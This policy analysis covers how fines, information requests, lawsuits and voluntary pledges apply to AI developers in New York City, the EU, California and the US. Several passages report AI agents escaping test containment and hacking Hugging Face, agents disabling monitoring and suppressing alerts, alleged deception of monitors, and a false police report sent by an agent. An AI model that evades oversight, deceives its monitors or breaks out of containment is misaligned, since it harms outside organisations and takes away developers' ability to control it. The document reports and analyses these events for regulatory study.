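For an employer with a biased tool, G also includes whatever it saves by keeping the audit secret. In 2023 a company paid $365,000 to settle the first federal case about bias in algorithmic hiring, which concerned age. If publishing a bad ratio added a 20% chance of a similar settlement, G would rise from $20,000 to $93,000, and the employer would comply only if the chance of the maximum fine were at least 17%. The federal government has since told its agencies to give such discrimination cases low priority. But according to National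 Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York State wrote this type of claim into its own law in December 2025, so publishing an honest audit may still put an employer at legal risk.

An employer can also avoid the fine by moving outside the law's scope, much like the agents who opt out of a regime in Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's model. It does not need an audit if it can show that recruiters give the software's score no more weight than an interview. Showing this may require only a change to its written procedures, which is likely to cost less than an audit, so a larger fine could lead more employers to rewrite their procedures without increasing the number of audits.

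Expected fines don't fully explain what employers did. Given the numbers in the first row, an employer weighing only fines would not have complied, yet a few dozen published audits. Others stopped using the tools in the city, even though the department had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024. Cautious lawyers and concern for reputation probably explain much of this. It is unclear whether applicants are better off when an employer drops the software, since human recruiters can also be biased and nobody has to audit them.

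New York City's experience is poor evidence that fines fail to change how companies use AI, because hardly any employer had reason to expect one. The incentive a fine creates depends largely on who the law covers, who looks for violations and what happens to complaints. A reward for publishing audits would at least have given employers, mostly those with good results, a reason to say that the law applied to them.

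### What the city has changed

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, proper tracking of complaints, staff training, closer reviews of audits and more use of the technology office. But it turned down the changes that, by the arithmetic above, mattered most. It declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. Much like the American cities that had tested their own letters, the department was mostly willing to improve its existing procedures but not to add new ones.

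It is hard to tell how far the department has kept its promises. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt were still discussing what would happen "if" the department carried out the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm sells bias audits and stands to gain if employers expect it too.

Bigger changes have come from a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. National Law Review's *Mayor Mamdani Issues Executive Order 'Cracking Down on Worker Abuse'* (2026) reports that the mayor ordered city agencies the same month to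 prioritize monitoring and enforcing worker-protection laws. The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) mentions a policy statement on AI enforcement that the department joined with two other city agencies. WilmerHale describes the department's contribution as a warning against algorithms that harm consumers or workers, and cites Local Law 144 as one of the laws the department can use.

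The department has shown that it can impose heavy sanctions in other fields. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle claims that it had underpaid its workers or paid them late. Under the settlement, DoorDash must also set up a system for workers to send trip details directly to the department, so the department's analysts will no longer have to wait for a 311 call.

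Nothing similar seems to have happened under Local Law 144, and no fines under it had been widely reported by late November 2026. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees but doesn't change enforcement. None of these measures changes the definition of a covered tool either. The new analysts may well find employers that screen applicants with software and have published no audit, but to fine an employer, the department would still have to prove that the employer's recruiters gave the software's score more weight than any other factor.

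## The European Union's enforcement against providers of general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Office enforces the part of the AI Act that applies to providers of general-purpose models, the companies that put such models on the European market. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk of losing control of them. The office can question developers directly, whereas New York City's consumer department mostly waits for complaints about employers. The largest developers also risk fines of billions of euros. The Act is therefore a much closer test of how frontier developers respond to sanctions, though its enforcement began only in August 2026.

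### From questions to fines

The powers run from mild to severe, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

1. The Office can request documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel of outside experts warns of a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
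3. It can require the provider to meet its obligations or reduce a serious risk.
4. It can restrict the model's availability, or make the provider withdraw or recall it.
5. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before the second or third step, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to address a risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and take no further action, which is a modest reward for settling early.

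*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out how evaluations and fines work. Evaluators can get as much access to a model as the provider's employees have, including to its source code and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. The Commission chooses the experts and must consider any contracts they had with the provider in the previous 12 months. This way of choosing experts is closer to that of Gujarat's reformed audits than to California's.

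To fine a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings and gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from the violation to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can therefore start by requesting information and still impose a fine later. In an urgent case, it can also block a model from the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

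### What the maximum fine would deter

A hypothetical provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. A six-month ban from the EU market would cost it €2.5 billion in sales. The table multiplies each figure by the chance that the Commission imposes that penalty.

| Chance of the sanction | Expected fine, at the maximum | Expected loss of sales from a six-month ban |
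|---|---|---|
| 5% | €30 million | €125 million |
| 10% | €60 million | €250 million |
| 25% | €150 million | €625 million |
| 100% | €600 million | €2.5 billion |

If skipping a safety measure saves the provider €100 million, the condition p × F ≥ G requires a 17% chance of the maximum fine or a 4% chance of the ban. If skipping it gives the provider a head start in the market worth €1 billion, the maximum fine is too small even if it is certain, but a 40% chance of the ban is enough.

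These figures somewhat overstate how strongly a ban would deter a provider. Lost sales are larger than lost profit, because a provider that stops serving European customers also saves the cost of running the model for them. A ban would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, so the Commission may be less willing to impose one. But the table may overstate the deterrent effect of a fine too, since a first fine could be well below the maximum. As in the models of an AI race, the power to delay or remove a product looks like a stronger deterrent than the power to take money.

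### What signing the code brings

The reward side of the regime is the voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta is the most prominent provider that has not. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

According to Christoph's summary of the Commission's guidelines, signatories to the code receive more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. When the duties began in August 2025, the Commission also promised to work closely with providers in the first year, "in particular those who adhere" to the code, according to the text carried by EUbusiness. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

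These benefits include neither payments nor immunity. If signing saves a company €2 million a year in paperwork, that may persuade it to sign, but it won't persuade it to take a €100 million safety measure it would rather skip, so the threat of fines has to.

Signing doesn't seem to have spared companies from questions either. OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories, and both received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received no requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The companies it asked about copyright had stayed out of such talks. Sparing cooperative companies saves staff time, but it has the same drawback as the EPA's promise of fewer inspections under Performance Track.

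### The first requests

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers before the Office, but both dates could be right if the Office sent the requests in batches.

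The number of recipients is also uncertain. Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, but that figure may be the total for both groups. The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. The Commission also enclosed guidance on how outside testing should work.

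The Commission's public statements stayed general over the next weeks. On 11 September, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, Virkkunen called for global AI rules and said that European law already required companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and limit the risk of losing control of a model. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, on cash.ch, reports that she said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That advice fell well short of a threat to recall a model.

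On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that the Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. But the requests Virkkunen described in a speech that day covered the same three topics as the August letters, and she didn't name any companies.

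The questions about the incidents themselves seem to have come later. On 9 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). So the requests that the press reported in October were most likely the general ones from August. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel helped write the new questions. The new questions cover every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether each one affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since.

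As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced formal proceedings or a fine against any model provider. Press reports of an "investigation" can mislead, since Virkkunen spoke in Lisbon of investigations as something the Commission could still open.

### Simple requests and formal decisions

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is usually a technical term in EU law. Mondaq explains the term for some of the AI systems that the Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own model. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the request comes as a formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer.

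Requests to model providers rest on a different provision, Article 91, which lawyers describe as stricter. Mondaq calls these requests legally binding, and Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing one is enough for a fine. If they are right, "simple" means only that the Commission adopted no formal decision, and a provider that ignored the letter would still risk a fine. If the rule for AI systems applied instead, providers would face no penalty for failing to respond, which would most benefit companies with the most to hide.

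The question has not mattered yet for the safety requests, since Virkkunen says all the companies replied. It could matter for the copyright group, whose members had already stayed away from voluntary talks. The next step up, getting access to a model, is clearer because the Commission does this by adopting a decision that specifies the technical means and a deadline.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

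The agents that hacked outside organisations did so during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Office has no authority over testing because of the Act's research exemption, Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. On this reading, a provider whose unreleased model escapes has not breached the Act, however much damage the model does, though victims could still seek redress under other laws.

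A Commission official read the Act differently, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during a test, but that the Act applies if the model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this happened with Hugging Face.

The lawyers' reading fits the wording better, because a model's escape is not a decision to sell it. The Commission can reply that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", although that phrase seems to describe planned trials rather than accidents. It can also appeal to the purpose of the rules, since loss of control is one of the risks providers must assess. The exemption would be harder to invoke if the model was already on sale when the company tested it. That may be one reason the November questions cover every incident and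 effects in the EU.

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Only a court can settle these points. If it agrees with the lawyers, the chance of a sanction under the Act for an escape during pre-release testing is zero, whatever the maximum fine.

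### Why the Office starts with questions

Virkkunen explained in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information. The Commission does the same under other laws. On 2 December, the day an EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect, it sent requests about such apps to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). So the Office probably followed a routine, rather than comparing requests with other tools and concluding that they would work best on AI developers.

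Staffing gives the AI Office another reason to go slowly. In June it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). With about 10 companies in the safety group, the unit has roughly four people per company, and they have other work. Christoph cites the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission was expanding the Office when its powers began (Fortune, 2026). But few outside experts can evaluate a frontier model either, and a letter takes far less of their time than an evaluation.

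The doubts about testing also make caution sensible. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the July incident and a court overturned the fine, the Commission could lose the power to act on similar incidents for years. Asking OpenAI what happened is much safer, and the answers might reveal a violation that doesn't depend on the disputed exemption.

Political caution may also help explain why the Commission hasn't gone further on AI. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under another law. But that fine shows that the Commission was willing to punish a large American company just before its AI powers began. The lack of staff and the legal doubts could also explain its restraint, and nothing the Office has done so far shows which explanation is right.

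### Sound graduated enforcement or weakness

The Office's defenders can point out that it didn't know enough to do more. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. An overseer needs facts before it can choose a remedy. The Office's questions also became more specific, which is how the pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite is supposed to work.

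Four months without a fine isn't unusual for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, whose rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph thinks those early proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously. Early proceedings might have the same effect on AI providers, but the AI Office hasn't opened any yet.

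By August, the Office had already spent a year in what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", so critics argue that the period of persuasion was long over when the first formal letters went out. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the incidents by the end of July, according to The Financial Express, but the detailed questions followed more than three months later, and a developer can do a great deal with a dangerous model in that time. Shimshack and Ward's study of polluters suggests that persuasion also depends on a credible threat, and the Office has not yet carried one out against any model provider.

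The Office's slow start on the escaped agents seems defensible, since both the facts and the law were unclear. It will be harder to defend if the Office receives full answers and does nothing with them. Slowness is already harder to defend in the case of the companies that published no summary of their training data, because that duty is fairly clear and anyone can check whether a summary exists. If those companies still haven't published one some months after a formal request, and the Office only writes to them again, its critics will have a strong case.

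There is little evidence so far that any of this has changed what developers do. The best example predates the enforcement powers. The EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and a Commission spokesperson told IAPP that it would secure access, if needed, once enforcement started in August. Anthropic agreed in June, although access only helps an overseer find dangers and does not remove them. The approaching deadline may have persuaded Anthropic, but so may political pressure or OpenAI's earlier decision to give the Commission access to one of its models.

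The replies to the August letters show that companies answer questions, but not that they work more safely. In the November letters, OpenAI and Anthropic were asked what they changed after the incidents. Their answers are not public, and embarrassment, lawsuits or the companies' own alarm, rather than enforcement, could explain even real changes.

Researchers have a better chance of measuring the effect of the copyright requests, because they could count how many recipients publish a summary and when. The count would be stronger evidence if the Office had written to a random half of the companies first and the rest a few months later. It could do this with its next round of letters at almost no cost.

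## California's disclosure law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

California also has a law for frontier developers, SB 53, but its fines are far smaller than the European Union's. When the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on older laws that apply to any business.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. Its strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law bars retaliation against employees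 who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law.

SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the developer. This arrangement resembles the model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues in which developers face sanctions only for breaking a promise to be safe. But every developer that signs in the model makes the same promise, whereas a developer under SB 53 can promise very little. It has some reason to do so, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

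The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under the strictest duties, and about 26 minutes of revenue for a hypothetical developer that makes $20 billion a year. The European maximum for the larger company would be $600 million. To match it, California would have to prove 600 violations that each deserved the top penalty.

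### The missing risk tiers

In September a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model is supposed to get a tier from one to three for each kind. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

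OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published evaluations of these models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. That doesn't fully answer the accusation, because according to the Midas Project the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. But OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. Whether that would break the law depends on the wording of OpenAI's promises and how much of an assessment SB 53 requires a developer to publish.

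Such violations are about as easy to detect as any in AI regulation, since anyone can read the documents that OpenAI publishes with each model. The law's weak point is the size of the fine, which would be at most $3 million for three violations, or $12 million if a court counted each of the 12 missing tiers separately. A developer that saved more than that by skipping the assessments would do better to pay the fine. Bonta does not seem to have taken any public action on the allegation.

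### From questions to a lawsuit

The state acted after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet in July and broke into Hugging Face. Bonta later said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. By 6 September he had opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

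This looks like graduated enforcement, and it moved faster than the European version. The state's account of the subpoena also fits the pattern of regulators getting harsher when a company doesn't cooperate. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) argues that if OpenAI did stonewall the investigation, it is hard to believe that its public statements about transparency are in good faith. That seems fair, but so far only the two sides know what OpenAI handed over.

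The lawsuit makes two claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it acted unfairly by developing such capable models without matching safeguards. The other is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in law means something that harms a community or a large number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm other companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

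Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". OpenAI disputes this allegation, and the case has barely begun.

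### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

Neither claim is based on SB 53. The complaint's title page lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law. The state seeks $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, not the $1 million available under SB 53.

The simplest explanation is that SB 53 doesn't cover the July incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, cites Politico's report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

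Another category in the law comes closer, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive their monitors. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which could violate SB 53 if the published framework contains the same rules. Bonta might therefore have been able to use SB 53, but he would have had to win several arguments about definitions for a penalty of perhaps a few million dollars.

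He may also have wanted stronger remedies. SB 53's enforcement section provides for fines, whereas the older laws allow a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. But this can't be the whole explanation. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so he could have cited a violation of SB 53 as another ground for the same court order. Vinyas's summary lists public nuisance, fraud and unfairness as the grounds under that law and doesn't mention SB 53. The omission suggests that the state's lawyers thought an SB 53 claim was weak or unnecessary.

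Either way, California's specialised law played no visible part in the state's response to the most notorious AI incident of the year. SB 53 is still useful, since its main purpose is to make developers publish their safety policies, and the Midas Project could not have made its accusation without OpenAI's framework. But the law leaves much unsafe testing unpunished. The state can use older laws against such testing, but developers can't know in advance which practices a judge will consider a nuisance. A court may penalise a reasonably careful developer or excuse a careless one, and in Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's model both kinds of error weaken the incentive to comply.

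Bonta also had something closer to a reward to offer, which was approval of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. According to Shopifreaks, he was one of the officials who cleared the restructuring in 2025, and the company signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Approval mattered a lot to OpenAI, but Bonta could grant it only once. After that, he could only threaten to enforce the agreement, and neither claim in the lawsuit is for breach of it.

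### How large the penalty could be

The penalty is $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The state has named two defendants, OpenAI's charitable foundation and the company itself, so each violation could cost them $5,000 together. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
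| Each agent that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each user who saw a misleading safety claim (hypothetical number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

Only the third total would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size, which may be one reason the complaint so heavily emphasizes OpenAI's public promises about safety. However, a court would probably be reluctant to impose $5 billion for statements that few users read.

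The amount of profit at issue is also uncertain, because the court would have to work out how much more OpenAI earned with unsafe tests than it would have earned from the same models with better safeguards. If weak safeguards let the company release a model several weeks earlier, that amount could be large but hard to prove.

A court order may therefore be the most important remedy. In the models of an AI race, slowing an unsafe developer deters it more than taking a small share of its income. If a judge required OpenAI to fix its testing environments before running its strongest models again, the delay could hurt the company more than any likely fine.

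### Suing one company

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He has a point that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeking court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint lists several incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, which it links to an Anthropic model.

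The state may still pursue other developers. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest argue that an overseer can reuse a single threat against one company after another, so starting with one company can be a sensible use of a small legal staff. This approach works only if the other developers believe they could be next. If they think the state sued OpenAI because its incident made the most headlines, they may conclude that they only need to avoid being the most notorious developer.

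Bonta also had a financial reason to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the state's shift from a deficit to a surplus is partly due to this money. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that an overseer can act against an industry its government depends on, although public alarm about AI had made a lawsuit politically easier.

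A more serious worry is that the lawsuit could discourage developers from reporting incidents. Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office about the 80 losses of control and published the finding that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state uses that finding against the company in its complaint, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A rival that reads the complaint might look less hard for such behaviour or not report it.

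In a settlement, California could reduce the penalty for incidents that OpenAI reported itself, much as the EPA does under its Audit Policy. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, and penalising a company for that gives others a reason to be more open. What other developers learn from the case will depend on whether the court seems to punish OpenAI for the incidents it disclosed or for withholding information.

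### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, before Bonta announced the investigation, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. The company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

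This would close much of the gap that the July incident exposed. But OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an attack on OpenAI's own systems, such as the one the complaint describes, in which agents gained administrator-level access. The proposed cybersecurity rules might help prevent such an attack, but the developer would not necessarily have to treat it as a serious incident.

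None of the changes Constantin lists would raise the $1 million cap on fines. A frontier developer might reasonably prefer a detailed law with small fines to open-ended lawsuits over public nuisance. It would also benefit if its rivals had to pay for the same monitoring. These motives don't make the proposal bad, and a clear duty to monitor models during testing would give developers better guidance than nuisance law does. But with the present fines, the duty would do little to deter a company that found the monitoring expensive.

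### What OpenAI changed before the lawsuit

Most of the changes OpenAI has described came before the lawsuit, and several came before the investigation was public.

| Month in 2026 | What California did | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|---|
| July | Began looking into the incident | Disclosed the break-in |
| August | Took no formal public action | Promised tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments; asked for a stricter SB 53 |
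| September | Announced a formal investigation; served a subpoena | Published a framework for disclosing incidents; disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites |
| October | Continued the investigation | Said it had strengthened safeguards and notified affected organisations; reported that agents could disable monitoring |
| November | Sued | Pointed to its reports, safeguards and framework |

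Neither the lawsuit nor the formal investigation can have caused the August promises, though OpenAI may have made them partly to head off such action. It is harder to tell what prompted the disclosure framework. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* dates the framework to 16 September, at least ten days after the investigation opened and about two weeks before the subpoena. The investigation may have prompted it, but so may embarrassment or the Midas Project's accusation, which Fortune had reported two days earlier. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by 1 October OpenAI was already describing stronger safeguards across its research systems.

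In its response to the lawsuit, OpenAI listed steps of the same kind and announced no new ones. It also faced a federal probe, questions from Europe and lawsuits from at least eight other states over harm from ChatGPT. Even without any of this, a company whose agents had attacked another business would have had good reason to improve its security.

Nearly all the evidence of improvement also comes from OpenAI. Nobody outside the company has shown that the new test environments would contain the agents that escaped in July. The October finding about disabled monitoring suggests that serious weaknesses remained after months of work.

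Even if the lawsuit produces no new safeguards, it could make existing ones last longer. OpenAI can drop a voluntary measure once news coverage fades or a rival pulls ahead, but it would risk further penalties if it ignored a court order. Outside testers could check whether safeguards last longer at OpenAI than at Anthropic and Meta, which the state has not sued despite similar incidents. The comparison would be rough, because the nonprofits have sued all three companies and OpenAI's incident drew the most attention. The case itself may produce better evidence, because the state can demand internal messages that show when and why OpenAI decided on each change.

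## Voluntary pledges and offers of reward in the United States

While California was investigating OpenAI, the federal government asked AI companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which created no new legal duties. Trump then called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

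### What the companies agreed to do

Under the one-page text, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia should each have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. The committee should make sure the company fixes any problems the team or the auditor finds.

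Some of this requires little of the companies, since many developers already have internal safety teams, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An outside audit is a bigger step, but each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Gujarat's plants also hired their own auditors under the old system, but those auditors' reports at least went to a regulator.

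Two months later the companies agreed on dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met them on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will set up the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

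The auditors may therefore arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. The "critical areas" that the controls must cover are also not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American news site Semafor. An auditor would struggle to fault a company for failing to monitor an area that nobody has listed. Still, the dates improve on the original text because they make it possible to tell when a company is late.

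### How companies kept their 2023 promises

An earlier set of promises gives some idea of what to expect. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

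They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. They averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing confidential information with the government.

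These scores measure publicly visible compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. This matters most for model weights, since a company has good reason not to reveal its defences to thieves. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero also largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores, because at least one company had published enough to pass each of the questions on weights.

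The scores can also make the pledges look more effective than they were. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, partly because half of them made no audio or visual models and passed automatically. All 16 published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces. Companies have reason to advertise their products, so they might have done this without a pledge. Similarly, the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of good-conduct programmes for factories looked better than their industries for much the same reason.

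Five of the six companies behind the new accord also signed in 2023 (xAI did not), and their scores averaged 71%. They start with a better record than most, although Nvidia scored only 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did about each part. A report on the accord would then come at the end of March 2027.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

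A company can also withdraw a promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide them.

The February 2026 version no longer contains that commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that the government has been slow to act on safety, and that one company may be unable to meet the hardest requirements alone. It cites a report in which RAND calls the highest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

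The race between developers is also part of the explanation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, summarise Anthropic's argument that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others didn't. The race model gives this some support, because a safe developer in the model earns almost nothing against an unsafe rival.

Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. That seems right, but the problem comes from letting developers measure their own compliance. A law with the same thresholds and self-assessment would have the same problem, and an outside tester would reduce it in either case.

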